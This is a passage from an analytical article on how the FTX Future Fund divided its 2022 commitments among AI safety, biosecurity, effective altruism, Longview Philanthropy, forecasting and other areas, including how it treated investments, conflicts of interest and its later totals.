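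A much looser rule could also count the $15 million for Longview and nearly $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, because both supported some AI work, and this would raise AI's share above 40 percent. But it would also count student groups, conferences and nuclear weapons policy as AI safety, and the same reasoning could include almost any longtermist grant.

A stricter definition of AI safety could also lower the figure. Elicit was a product as well as a research project, and someone who doubted that building it made AI safer could leave out Ought's $5 million, which would reduce the narrow share to 11 percent.

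### Why AI received 15 percent

On its website, the Future Fund called AI the development "most likely to dramatically alter the trajectory of humanity this century". Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) repeated the claim in September in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* and said that AI was therefore one of the fund's top priorities. Even the broader share of 20 percent looks low given that view, though a fund can hold it and still doubt that the AI safety field can use most of the fund's money well.

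One possible reason for the low share is that few AI safety projects could use large sums. Only four of the AI awards on the July list were for $500,000 or more. Most of the money for this kind of research goes on salaries, whereas a vaccine company can spend $10 million on trials. Beckstead and colleagues also complained that the open call produced fewer scalable projects than they wanted. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the team preferred projects that began small and could grow after showing results. The complaint was about applications in general, so it doesn't show that AI was worse than other areas. However, at least one organisation concerned with AI safety could take far more than the Future Fund's whole budget for the field, since FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic.

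Open Philanthropy already spent heavily on AI safety, which may also have mattered, since the Future Fund's staff expected other funders to back their best grants anyway. This is a weak explanation for AI in particular, because Open Philanthropy also funded biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, and the Future Fund's staff committed $18 million to the first and $24 million to the second.

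The FTX Future Fund team's plan for 2022 is better evidence. The team mainly aimed to test ways of giving money and set no budgets by area, so AI could end up with 15 percent without anyone deciding that it should. At the launch, the team expected that it might need to do "significant prioritization" if it began recruiting founders for its own projects. It also said that if its decentralised methods failed, it would probably move towards choosing projects itself. The plan explains why the shares didn't have to match the team's priorities, but not why AI's share was low, especially since regrantors, the most independent of the decision-makers, gave AI more than a third of their money.

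The disagreement about priorities that staff had acknowledged at the launch may also have held down AI's share. The numerical estimates of AI risk in the September announcement were Beckstead's own, according to a footnote, and didn't necessarily represent the views of the team or its donors. But none of the staff published a preferred split of the money, so it isn't possible to tell whether the disagreement had this effect.

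Beckstead's estimates help to show what calling AI a top priority meant in practice. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do any job a person can do for $25 an hour or less. The AI Worldview Prize offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of these estimates as far as a stated threshold:

| Proposition | Beckstead's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
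|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control of it will cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Beckstead gave no estimate for AGI by 2070, but it should lie between the 20 percent for 2043 and the 60 percent for 2100. Multiplying that range by 15 percent gives a 3 to 9 percent chance that AGI will arrive by 2070 and lead to such a catastrophe. That is high enough to make AI a leading concern for a longtermist fund. How much the fund should spend also depends on how far extra money would lower the risk.

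The team designed the prize to expose its assumptions to criticism. Beckstead and colleagues listed three ways they might be wrong: the concern with AI could be a "misguided sideshow", the fund could be giving AI too little attention, or it could be working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one was true. They offered $1.5 million for moving their estimated probability of catastrophe, or of AGI by 2043, below 3 percent or above 75 percent, and $200,000 for a new standard reference or critique. They promised at least six prizes, worth at least $195,000 in total, even if nobody changed their minds. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, could recommend further prizes if it thought the fund had judged an entry unfairly.

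The announcement is also the best evidence that the team expected to spend much more on AI. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that better answers would change how they allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)" and could keep them from wasting that much. They said they had already spent "tens of millions" on AI, which fits both the June total and McAleese's estimate. Even $200 million would be about six times McAleese's figure. The money was not budgeted for AI, and the team would have spent it elsewhere if they had concluded that AI was a sideshow. But the statement suggests that the 15 percent share in June reflected an early stage of the fund's giving more than a settled view of how much AI should get.

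The contest was due to close on 23 December 2022. After the team resigned, Beckstead warned in a note added to the announcement that FTX was very unlikely to pay the prizes, and encouraged entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest.

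## Biosecurity: $30 million in 30 grants and investments

By mid-June 2022 the Future Fund had committed half as much again to biosecurity as to AI, in fewer than half as many awards. The average biosecurity award was about $1 million, against about $260,000 for AI, but the gap was very different in each of the fund's three streams. These figures come from dividing the amounts that Beckstead and colleagues published by the number of awards:

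| Stream | Average biosecurity award | Average AI award | Biosecurity total minus AI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | $6M (3 awards) | $5M (1 award) | $13M |
| Open call | $750,000 (16 awards) | $330,000 (15 awards) | $7M |
| Regranting | $90,000 (11 awards) | $180,000 (60 awards) | −$10M |

The staff put more into biosecurity than into AI mainly because they made three awards in biosecurity and only one in AI. In the open call, the two areas received almost the same number of awards, but the average biosecurity award was more than twice as large. The open call's 53 awards in other areas were also smaller on average, at about $280,000. Biosecurity projects probably needed more money to cover laboratory work, equipment and prototypes.

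Biosecurity regrants were small. Much of the difference between them and AI regrants came from the $5 million regranted to Ought, without which the average AI regrant was about $100,000. Grants for one person to study or change careers were similar in size across fields.

Braden Leach, a recent law graduate from Berkeley, received a $175,000 biosecurity regrant to research and write at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A regrantor had come across Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and offered to fund full-time work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, while Leach was deciding whether to accept a job at a law firm. The grant was roughly a sixth of the money regrantors gave to biosecurity.

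The fund called this area Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe, so the $30 million may include some work on rebuilding after other kinds of disaster. Beckstead and colleagues did not describe any such awards.

### HelixNano and the other staff-led awards

The fund invested $10 million, a third of its biosecurity money, in the company HelixNano to support preclinical and Phase 1 trials of a vaccine meant to work against many variants of Covid-19. Preclinical work tests a product in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 is the first test in people, usually a few dozen volunteers, and mainly checks whether the product is safe and at what dose. Even after a successful Phase 1 trial, the vaccine would have needed larger and much more expensive trials to show whether it prevented disease.

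Such a vaccine could protect people against variants that have not yet appeared. Manufacturers had been updating their Covid-19 vaccines after each important variant emerged, by which time many people had already caught it. Beckstead and colleagues did not explain why a fund concerned with the long-term future would choose Covid-19, which did not threaten humanity's survival. Perhaps they hoped that the same methods would help against a worse virus later.

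The main argument against the investment is that governments and drug companies were already putting billions of dollars into Covid-19 vaccines. A small company could easily spend its money on a problem that a larger company was about to solve.

Something like this happened to Alvea, a start-up founded in response to the Omicron variant. It took its first vaccine into a Phase 1 trial in less than six months, but early efficacy results were disappointing, and regulators had meanwhile made it easier for the established manufacturers to update their vaccines. Alvea dropped the vaccine. HelixNano was working on a product designed to avoid the need for constant updates, but it faced the same competitors.

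Beckstead and colleagues did not name the other two staff-led biosecurity awards, which totaled about $8 million. At least one was therefore worth about $4 million or more, which is larger than the $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure that the team listed among five of its largest staff-led awards. The fund's website is no longer much help in identifying them because it went offline in December 2022, as Vipul Naik (2022) noted in *FTX Future Fund's website is down*. A copy survived at the time on a site that probably belonged to the fund's web designer.

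### How an investment differs from a grant

A charity spends a grant on the agreed purpose and does not have to repay it. An investor usually gets shares in the company in exchange for its money, and may get back more than it paid, or nothing. An investment therefore costs a philanthropist the price minus the value of the stake.

Suppose a $10 million stake had a one in ten chance of becoming worth $50 million and would otherwise be worthless. Its expected value would be $5 million, so buying it would cost the fund as much, on average, as a $5 million grant. These numbers are invented, because Beckstead and colleagues did not publish the terms of the HelixNano deal, but a vaccine company at such an early stage can easily fail.

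Even a failed company may return something. When Alvea eventually closed, it gave its remaining money back to its investors.

Adding grants and investments together is reasonable when measuring how much money the fund committed in 2022. The $10 million invested in HelixNano was unavailable for anything else that year, whatever the shares might later be worth.

Without HelixNano, biosecurity falls to 29 awards worth about $20 million, and the fund's total falls from $132 million to $122 million. Biosecurity's share drops from 23 to 16 percent, while AI's rises from 15 to 16 percent. The published amounts are too rounded to show which area is larger. The average biosecurity award is still about $690,000, more than two and a half times the average for AI.

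The published tables don't rule out that the two unnamed staff-led awards were also investments, though there is no particular reason to think so. If they were, the fund had committed only about $12 million to biosecurity in grants, well below its $20 million for AI.

Like the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy mixed grants and investments, though not consistently. Its *Alvea* page records a $5 million investment in the company in May 2022, in the same format as a grant. In January 2019, it recommended a grant of up to $17.5 million to Sherlock Biosciences, a company developing tests for viruses, together with a separate investment. Its *Sherlock Biosciences* page lists $17.5 million, which matches the grant alone. The two funders' headline figures don't treat investments in the same way, so a comparison of their biosecurity spending would need to adjust for this.

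Funders can have charitable reasons for buying shares in a company. Sherlock's technology might lead to a paper-strip test that gave results in less than an hour, for use in field clinics or at home. Open Philanthropy wrote that the company's founders and staff shared its goal of making a test for any virus available worldwide. A company may be best placed to develop and sell such a test, and a philanthropic investor can accept a lower return than an ordinary one.

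### What the open call found

The open call supplied $12 million of the biosecurity money, and its projects had a different emphasis from HelixNano's. Most of those Beckstead and colleagues described would be useful against many pathogens, including ones nobody has identified yet.

SecureBio received $1.2 million to hire several key staff for three lines of work:

- Screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the genetic material for a dangerous virus. SecureBio wanted all such orders checked.
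- A reliable early warning system for new outbreaks.
- Better protective equipment, and a way of delivering it to essential workers when they needed it.

Michael Robkin and Greg Liu of Virginia Tech also received grants for better protective equipment. Two more grants were for sterilisation. Justin Mares received $140,000 to study whether electromagnetic radiation could feasibly inactivate viruses, and Emilio Alarcon of the University of Ottawa received the other. The fund also approved grants for the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal system for verifying that its members comply.

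The awards to SecureBio and Mares total $1.34 million. The other 14 biosecurity awards in the open call therefore averaged about $760,000, so SecureBio's grant was larger than most but not exceptional.

The team's examples support their judgement that the call was better at finding new projects in biosecurity than in other areas. They listed six of the 16 biosecurity awards as such discoveries: those to Robkin, Liu, Mares, Alarcon, MITRE and the Council on Strategic Risks. They mentioned only one of the 15 AI awards, Lionel Levine's. The lists were illustrative, so the true difference could be smaller.

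Biosecurity may have done better because many of the relevant experts worked outside effective altruism. An engineer who designs respirators or a chemist who studies sterilisation had little reason to know the fund's staff, but could describe a useful project without first learning much about longtermism. AI safety, by contrast, was a small field in which the fund already had many contacts. This explanation fits the examples, but the team did not offer it.

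SecureBio was not on the list of discoveries, and it had access to other money. Open Philanthropy has recommended three grants to it, totalling nearly $8.9 million: $1.4 million for research on the risks of advanced biotechnology, $4 million for general support, and $3.4 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, a programme that looks for signs of new pathogens in genetic material. SecureBio's work probably depended less on the Future Fund than the smaller projects did.

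The open call might have added more to the biosecurity total after June. Beckstead and colleagues named Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who co-founded SecureBio, among the applicants with new, interesting and large proposals. They were also excited about two applications still pending further details, and their wording suggests these may have been Esvelt's.

### Other Bankman-Fried money for pandemic work

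On 28 February 2022, the day the Future Fund opened, ProPublica (2022) announced a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family foundation. The money was for a team of journalists who would spend three years investigating the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratory safety and preparations for future outbreaks. ProPublica planned to hire a team leader, an editor, three reporters, a data reporter and a developer.

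ProPublica received $1.6 million, about a third of the promised amount. In December 2022 it ended its relationship with the foundation and said it would return the money. In November 2023 it agreed with the group managing FTX's bankruptcy to do so, so the grant should end up costing the Bankman-Fried side nothing.

A much larger sum went to life-science companies. In July 2023 the managers of the bankrupt businesses went to court to recover about $71.5 million, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Seeks to Recover $71M From Its Philanthropic and Life Science Arms* (2023). They alleged that the FTX Foundation and a body called Latona had taken the money from FTX and Alameda Research to invest in and donate to the companies. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* (2023) dates the investments to between February and October 2022 and lists Lumen Bioscience, GreenLight Biosciences, Genetic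 Networks and 4J Therapeutics among the recipients.

Nearly three-quarters of the money, $53.25 million, went to Platform Life Sciences, according to the newsletter article *TOGETHER Files 2 extra*. The company ran the TOGETHER trial, which tested existing drugs as treatments for Covid-19. Bankman-Fried set up Latona in the Bahamas and hired a former colleague, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, to lead it. Latona was incorporated only on 9 May 2022, so the earliest investments must have been made some other way.

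Most of this money was clearly not included in the Future Fund's June figure, since the payment to Platform Life Sciences alone was larger than the fund's whole biosecurity total. Some of the remaining $18 million or so could in principle have been included, because the Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation and its two unnamed staff-led awards could have been among the smaller investments in the lawsuit. If so, adding the two totals would count up to about $8 million twice.

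The table below shows how the comparison with AI changes as the definition widens. The third row adds to the fund's full $30 million for biosecurity, and each later row adds to the one before, assuming no double counting.

| What the totals include | Biosecurity and pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund without HelixNano | $20M | $20M |
| Future Fund, all June commitments | $30M | $20M |
| Plus the ProPublica grant | $35M | $20M |
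| Plus the life-science money | $107M | $20M |
| Plus FTX's investment in Anthropic | $107M | $520M |

In the table, biosecurity first looks level with AI, then far ahead of it, then far behind. The periods also differ, with the life-science figures running to October and the Future Fund's stopping in mid-June. Using McAleese's estimate of $32 million for AI by August would narrow the gap in the fourth row but not change the order.

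If the life-science investments count as evidence of Bankman-Fried's priorities, so does the investment in Anthropic, since both were outside the Future Fund's reported grantmaking. But he may have had motives for investing other than the causes the companies appeared to serve. The bankruptcy lawyers argued that the life-science deals were for his "personal aggrandizement" and that he expected them to bring goodwill and political influence, with pandemic preparedness as the stated reason. The lawyers were trying to recover the money, so they had an interest in describing the deals that way. Even if they were wrong about his motives, Latona had its own leader, and its spending is weak evidence of how the Future Fund's staff ranked biosecurity and AI.

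## Effective altruism, epistemic institutions and the smaller areas

By June 2022, the Future Fund had committed about $34 million to effective altruism in 61 awards, more than to either biosecurity or AI. Two-fifths of this was a single $13.9 million grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran conferences, supported student groups and maintained online resources for the movement. The grant was for general support, so the centre could choose how to divide it among these activities. The other 60 awards came to about $20 million, an average of roughly $335,000.

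The fund's staff chose ten of the 61 awards, and their choices averaged about $1.1 million even excluding the centre's grant. The ten open call awards averaged $300,000 and the 41 regrants about $170,000. Lightcone Infrastructure's $2 million award was probably one of the staff's ten.

Beckstead and colleagues also described several smaller community projects:

- Non-trivial Pursuits received $1 million through the open call to help students learn about careers working on the world's most pressing problems.
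- The Effective Ideas Blog Prize, a staff-led award of $900,000, rewarded writing that would start a wider public conversation about effective altruism and longtermism.
- A contest for critiques of effective altruism received $100,000 in prize money through a regrantor.

They did not give each project's area. Non-trivial Pursuits could also count as a talent programme, and the blog prize could come under Values and Reflective Processes.

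### The case for paying for people

A fund can pay a researcher's salary for a year and get a year of research, but a programme that persuades someone to change career may yield decades of work, most of which other employers will pay for.

As an invented example, suppose a student programme costs $1 million and leads ten people to spend 20 years each on reducing catastrophic risks. That is 200 years of work at $5,000 a year, which is very cheap. But if nine of the ten would have chosen the same career anyway, the programme has added only 20 years of work, at $50,000 a year, and the fund might do as well to hire someone directly. The real numbers are hard to find because nobody can observe what the participants would have done without the programme.

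The Future Fund similarly wanted to help people with established careers, and students, leave what they were doing to work on problems that affect the long-term future, according to a passage from its website that a reader quoted under the fund's launch announcement. The fund suggested fellowships, prizes, higher pay, start-up incubators and teaching buyouts, which pay a university to release a lecturer from teaching.

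The open call gave the fund another reason to invest in people. Its most promising applications had come largely from within the movement and the fund's existing fields, and a larger movement should supply more of them. But a fund that pays for a movement's growth and then finds its best applicants there may be overlooking people outside it.

The team's request for less "meta" work seems to conflict with its spending. It made the request while reviewing the open call, where effective altruism received only 11 percent of the money, compared with 33 percent in the staff-led stream. The staff may have been objecting to a particular type of proposal. They complained that many applications were vague, and they preferred a first draft or a prototype to an abstract description. They also thought it healthier for effective altruists to ask what they could make happen than to debate what the movement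 should do. These views are compatible with spending $14 million on conferences and student groups.

That would explain the remark, but the fund still spent more on the movement than on any of the problems the movement hoped to solve. The $14 million may also have achieved less than its size suggests. The staff expected other funders to support the best staff-led grants anyway, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was an established organisation. If another funder would have covered the Centre's budget, the Future Fund's grant mainly freed that funder's money for something else.

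### Recipients' ties to the fund's team

Kulish (2022), in the *New York Times* article *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, reported that a significant share of the fund's grants had gone to groups building the effective altruism movement, many of which had ties to Bankman-Fried's advisers. MacAskill had helped to found the Centre for Effective Altruism and chaired its British board, while Beckstead chaired its American subsidiary. Both also advised Longview Philanthropy, which received the fund's largest award, $15 million. Kahn also drew attention to the grants to the Centre and Longview.

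Together the two grants came to $28.9 million, 22 percent of the fund's June total and about 40 percent of the staff-led money. Two members of a very small team therefore had formal roles at the organisations that received more than a fifth of the fund's commitments. Kulish added that the FTX Foundation had little or no oversight from outside Bankman-Fried's circle. Its board consisted of his colleagues and fellow donors Ellison, Wang and Singh.

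These ties created a conflict of interest, but they don't show that the grants were bad, and an independent funder might have made both. Longtermist philanthropy was a small field, so anyone with enough experience to run the Future Fund would probably have had connections to many of its likely recipients.

The handling of the conflict is harder to judge, because it is not clear from the June report whether Beckstead and MacAskill stayed out of the two decisions. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they checked regrantors' recommendations for conflicts of interest, but they described no similar check on staff-led awards, which included the fund's largest. The opening post of the EA Forum discussion *NY Times on the FTX implosion's impact on EA* called Kulish's coverage fair and pointed to a comment by Aaron Chang, who thought the most glaring issue was "loose norms" about boards and conflicts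 of interest between funders and grantees.

The conflict also affects how well the area shares indicate the fund's priorities, because these two grants changed the shares so much. If personal knowledge of the two organisations influenced the decisions, the shares partly reflect whom the team knew and trusted.

### Longview's $15 million

Longview Philanthropy finds and checks projects for donors, and makes grants from money it holds. The Future Fund's award was meant to support nuclear weapons policy and global priorities research, the study of which problems most deserve attention and money. The Future Fund committed 30 times as much as the $500,000 that EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* listed from Open Philanthropy, the largest longtermist funder, as of July 2022.

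Apart from Longview's grant, the Other category contained 16 awards, together worth about $1 million. They may include a regrantor's $150,000 grant to Moncef Slaoui, which doesn't clearly fit another category. The grant was for writing a memoir about directing Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

Beckstead and colleagues called the Longview award probably the most distinctive of the staff-led grants. They saw it as another experiment in regranting, through an organisation instead of individuals. The Future Fund recorded individual regrantors' grants under the appropriate areas, but Longview's $15 million appears as a single award because Longview chose its own recipients.

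This also raised the fund's total. The fund didn't count an individual regrantor's unspent budget as a commitment. If it had treated Longview the same way, the $15 million would have entered the total only as Longview found projects and the fund approved them. The June figure would have been $117 million plus whatever Longview had recommended by then.

#### The nuclear programme

Longview Philanthropy's nuclear security programme is the best clue to how it would have used the money. Longview began considering grants in this area in December 2021 because the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about half of the field's philanthropic funding, was leaving. MacArthur's share was 54 percent of $51.9 million in 2018 by one count, and 45 percent of $81 million by another. Longview thought that exceptional people would lose support and that a new funder could focus the field on the most extreme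 risks. It recruited Carl Robichaud, who had run the field's second-largest grantmaking programme at the Carnegie Corporation, to help lead the work.

Marginal Revolution's *New nuclear security grants* (March 2022) reproduced Longview's announcement that the programme would have up to $10 million initially. Longview had so far committed one grant, $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks. Most of that was to develop and promote policies to make a conflict less likely to escalate into nuclear war. Smaller parts were for a training fellowship and a pilot project on calculating the effects of nuclear weapons in a way that more experts would accept.

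In December 2022, a month after FTX went bankrupt, Longview noted on the announcement that the $10 million was now "to be determined" while it looked for new funders. Longview didn't name the funder it had lost, but the timing strongly suggests it was the Future Fund. If so, nuclear security might have accounted for as much as two-thirds of the $15 million.

The area in the June table closest to nuclear policy is Great Power Relations, which had $2 million. Adding $10 million would make it the fourth-largest area, ahead of talent programmes and epistemic institutions.

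#### Why the final split is unknown

Longview also supported work on AI and biosecurity. In December 2022 the Longtermism Fund, a separate fund that Longview advised, announced its first grants, which totaled $175,000. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence received $70,000, SecureBio $60,000, Rethink Priorities' longtermism team $30,000 and the Council on Strategic Risks $15,000 for nuclear weapons policy. AI received 40 percent of the total and nuclear policy less than 9 percent.

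The table below shows how different uses of Longview's $15 million would affect the Future Fund's area totals:

| Assumed use of the $15M | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear policy and great power relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned, as in June | $20M | $30M | $2M |
| $10M for nuclear policy, $5M for global priorities research | $20M | $30M | $12M |
| Same proportions as the Longtermism Fund's first grants | $26M | $35M | $3M |

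The last two rows are illustrations. The nuclear programme's $10 million was a possible maximum, and the Longtermism Fund was distributing a small amount of other donors' money after the Future Fund had closed. If Longview had spent everything on AI, which its stated plans make very unlikely, AI's share of the $132 million would have risen from 15 to 27 percent.

A complete list of Longview Philanthropy's grants wouldn't show the Future Fund's share either, unless it also identified the source of the money for each grant. Longview works with donors who may pay recipients themselves through a foundation or a donor-advised fund, and it also transfers money from its own funds.

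Some grants through intermediaries are easier to classify. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* reported a $1.5 million award to a global health centre at Stanford University, which was to divide the money into seed grants, small sums to start new projects, on preventing the next pandemic. The cause is clear even though the final recipients are unknown. The $3.9 million for the Long-Term Future Fund is more like Longview's case, because that fund could choose among several causes.

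Intermediaries also make it easy to count money twice. If Longview passed on $1 million of the Future Fund's grant and published it as its own, anyone who added the two organisations' totals would count that $1 million twice. The Council on Strategic Risks won a biosecurity grant directly through the Future Fund's open call and also received nuclear security money from Longview, so its name alone doesn't identify the cause a grant supported.

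### Epistemic institutions

The Future Fund used the label "epistemic institutions" for forecasting, prediction markets, data and other work meant to improve public judgement. By June it had made 21 awards in this area, worth about $8 million. Twelve were regrants, nine came through the open call, and none was staff-led.

Better judgement could help with every other problem on the fund's list. For example, a government that knows how likely a pandemic is can decide how much to spend preparing for it. But the benefit is hard to measure, because a good forecast helps only if somebody acts on it.

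The largest known award was $2 million to launch the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. It paid for a director and a team of expert forecasters, who would predict trends in Our World in Data's charts and other matters important to the long-term future. The centre planned to put particular effort into explaining its forecasts, which lets readers look for mistakes in the reasoning and revise the estimates when circumstances change.

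The centre kept operating after its first funder closed. Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre — Alternative Protein Forecasting* lists a later $116,707 contract from Open Philanthropy for forecasts about alternatives to animal products. Open Philanthropy classed the contract as experimental and gave it less scrutiny than usual, so it is only modest evidence of the centre's quality.

The Future Fund invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that would pay $1 trades at 70 cents, the price implies about a 70 percent chance of the event. Traders who think that is too low can buy, which pushes the price up. Manifold used play money, so accurate traders gained status instead of cash, and the market depended on people caring about their scores.

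Manifold was also experimenting with charity prediction markets and impact certificates. An impact certificate is a claim to the credit for a charitable project. An investor can fund the project at the start, receive the certificate and sell it to a philanthropist if the project succeeds. The investor bears the risk of failure, so the philanthropist pays only for results.

The Public Editor Project received $500,000 to label misinformation and faulty reasoning in popular news articles, using human feedback and machine learning. Software could presumably help a small group of people cover many more articles than they could read themselves. But it would also repeat their mistakes and biases across those articles, and readers who distrusted the group would have little reason to trust its labels.

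Apollo Academic Surveys received $250,000 through the open call to collect the views of academic experts in many fields and publish them free online. A newspaper reader may see one economist support a policy and another oppose it without learning which view most economists hold. A survey can show this if enough experts reply and the organisers choose them fairly. Beckstead and colleagues thought their list of project ideas, which included "expert polling for everything", had played a major part in shaping Apollo.

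The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute received $200,000 to develop Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates with uncertain numbers. Someone planning a summer school, for example, might expect 80 to 120 students at a cost of $3,000 to $6,000 each, which gives a total between $240,000 and $720,000. If the two numbers vary independently, the lowest and highest totals are unlikely because each requires two extremes at once. Squiggle can combine the ranges and show which totals are more probable. This is especially useful for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations that multiply several guesses together.

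These five awards total $3.95 million, about half of the category. Four of them were regrants, which made up $3.7 million of the roughly $4 million that regrantors gave to epistemic institutions. The other eight regrants must have been about $100,000 each or less.

#### Our World in Data and other later awards

Much of the forecasting money went to projects based on data from the website Our World in Data. The fund supported projects by the Swift Centre and the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc to forecast the site's charts. It also supported a tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, on 30 of the site's measures, including carbon dioxide emissions, supercomputer performance and nuclear stockpiles. The tournament asked for predictions 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead.

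When several teams forecast similar trends, people can compare their predictions and see who does best, so the overlap isn't necessarily wasteful. But only the shorter forecasts can be tested soon. A 100-year forecast made in 2022 can't be tested until 2122, and forecasters who do well over one year may not do well over a century.

The fund then offered Our World in Data itself $7.5 million, but its trustees turned the offer down. The June total can't have included this offer, because the five awards above already account for almost half of the $8 million. Adding it would have nearly doubled the category, to $15.5 million. The category's share of the fund's commitments would have risen from 6 to about 11 percent, and its average award from $380,000 to about $700,000.

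That offer is good evidence that the fund cared a great deal about public data, though it doesn't belong in a total of money that recipients accepted. The rest of the epistemic institutions area looks like modest experiments that outsiders proposed.

After June, the fund also listed $1.2 million for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The institute studies how to do the most good, which could count as epistemic work, as Values and Reflective Processes, or as Research That Can Help Us Improve. The last area had only about $1 million in June, so this grant alone would have more than doubled its total. The grant also overlaps with Longview's $15 million, which was partly for global priorities research.

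### Talent programmes

The Empowering Exceptional People category had 18 awards worth about $10 million. Half of that was the Atlas Fellowship's $5 million for high-school students. The staff made two other awards in the category, and the rounded totals suggest these were worth less than about $500,000 combined.

The team thought Atlas was clearly the kind of scalable project it had found too rarely in the open call. A scholarship programme can grow by adding students, although later students may benefit less if the programme has already found the most promising ones.

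Ray Amjad received $300,000 through the open call to build an organisation that would search for top young students around the world and connect them with support and resources. The fund also backed the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, which looked for talented children in India. According to Devex, the foundation had expected several years of support and had to look for other donors when FTX collapsed.

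These programmes would take a long time to produce benefits. A 17-year-old who received an Atlas scholarship in 2022 might not begin a research career until about 2030. That delay matters more for a problem that may become urgent within ten years than for one that will last for a century.

### Economic growth and the exploratory areas

The remaining five areas received 39 awards, or 15 percent of the total, and about 10 percent of the money. Economic Growth was the largest, with nine awards worth about $7 million.

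When the fund launched, a reader commented that its interest in economic growth departed slightly from effective altruism's usual preference for working on specific risks. The staff replied that growth also looked good from a longtermist point of view and that they wanted to see what ideas people would propose. The argument for growth is that small improvements compound. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is about seven times larger after a century, compared with about twelve times larger at 2.5 percent. The main longtermist objection is that faster growth may bring dangerous technologies sooner, before anyone has learned to control them.

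Regrantors made five awards for growth, totaling about $5 million. These averaged about $1 million, compared with about $185,000 for regrants overall, so one or two large grants may make up most of the category. The open call produced only one growth award, worth less than $1 million.

Values and Reflective Processes had 13 awards worth about $3 million. The staff chose three of these, worth $2 million. If the blog prize was one of the three, it made up nearly half of that $2 million. Great Power Relations had six awards worth $2 million, three from regrantors and three from the open call. Space Governance had seven awards worth less than $1 million.

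These small sums don't necessarily mean the fund thought the subjects unimportant. Beckstead and colleagues described some areas, including space governance, as very exploratory. They had hoped that publishing a few ideas would attract interesting proposals, but received fewer than they wanted. They also thought many applicants had forced unrelated projects to fit the fund's areas. The fund accepted two applications on space governance out of the more than 1,700 applications it received in the open call.

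## Later totals, and how much was paid

By 1 September 2022 the Future Fund had committed about $160 million or about $210 million, depending on whether the larger of two published figures already included regrants. The June figures fit $210 million better. Recipients had probably received $70 million to $120 million of the total by the time FTX collapsed, and some later paid the money back.

### $160 million or $210 million

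The fund kept separate public lists of grants and regrants. On the grants page, it wrote that it had committed over $160 million as of 1 September, and Kahn reported that figure in November as the amount awarded. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, gave a higher total in a short item titled *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). It reported that the fund's staff had committed the $160 million and regrantors had promised over $50 million more.

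On the first reading, $160 million is the total and the $50 million in regrants is part of it. On the second, the two figures cover different awards and should be added together. The June report gave separate amounts for each funding stream, so it is possible to work out how fast each would have had to grow:

| Stream | Mid-June | 1 September, if $160M includes regrants | 1 September, if regrants are extra |
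|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led and open call | $100M | $110M | $160M |
| Regranting | $31M | $50M | $50M |
| **Total** | **$132M** | **$160M** | **$210M** |

On either reading, regranting grew by about $19 million, roughly $7.6 million a month. This is a little slower than in the spring, so the $50 million figure is believable.

If $160 million is the total, the staff added only about $10 million in two and a half months. They had $25 million of grants almost ready in June, so most of those would have had to fall through, unless many were regrants. The staff also offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data and listed $1.2 million for the Global Priorities Institute after June. Those two awards would account for $8.7 million of that $10 million.

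If regrants are counted separately, the staff added about $60 million. That is a large amount given that they held no new open call and had said staff-led grantmaking would continue only in the background. But they had made $73 million of staff-led awards in the three and a half months after the launch, about $21 million a month. At that pace, they would have added $52 million by September.

The best evidence for the lower total of $160 million is that the $132 million committed by June and the $25 million then pending add up to $157 million. But that leaves only $3 million for new regrants, which had grown by $19 million according to ChainCatcher's figures.

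The second reading is therefore more likely, though ChainCatcher may have added two figures that the fund didn't mean to be added. The fund had committed at least $160 million by September, and probably about $210 million. Both totals are well above the $100 million minimum it announced for the year, and are respectively 16 and 21 percent of the $1 billion it thought it could deploy.

AI's share also depends on which total is used. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for AI safety by August is 20 percent of $160 million but 15 percent of $210 million. With the higher total, AI's share would hardly have changed since June.

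### The other totals

Several other totals appeared in the press and on the EA Forum in late 2022. Most of them measured something else.

In October, The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number* reported that the FTX Foundation had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. In an article the following month, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, Kulish attributed both figures to the foundation. He added that it was unclear how much of the money had reached recipients and how much the foundation had earmarked for later instalments.

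The $90 million is unlikely to be an up-to-date total of commitments, because the fund had reported $132 million in June. It may be the amount the fund had paid by early autumn. In that case, the fund had paid 56 percent of its September commitments if the lower reading of that total is right, or 43 percent if the higher one is. The $90 million could also be an old figure that the foundation had not updated, so it isn't enough on its own to show how much the fund had paid.

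The remaining $50 million of the foundation's $140 million went through its other programmes. This is separate from the $50 million in regrants, which were part of the Future Fund.

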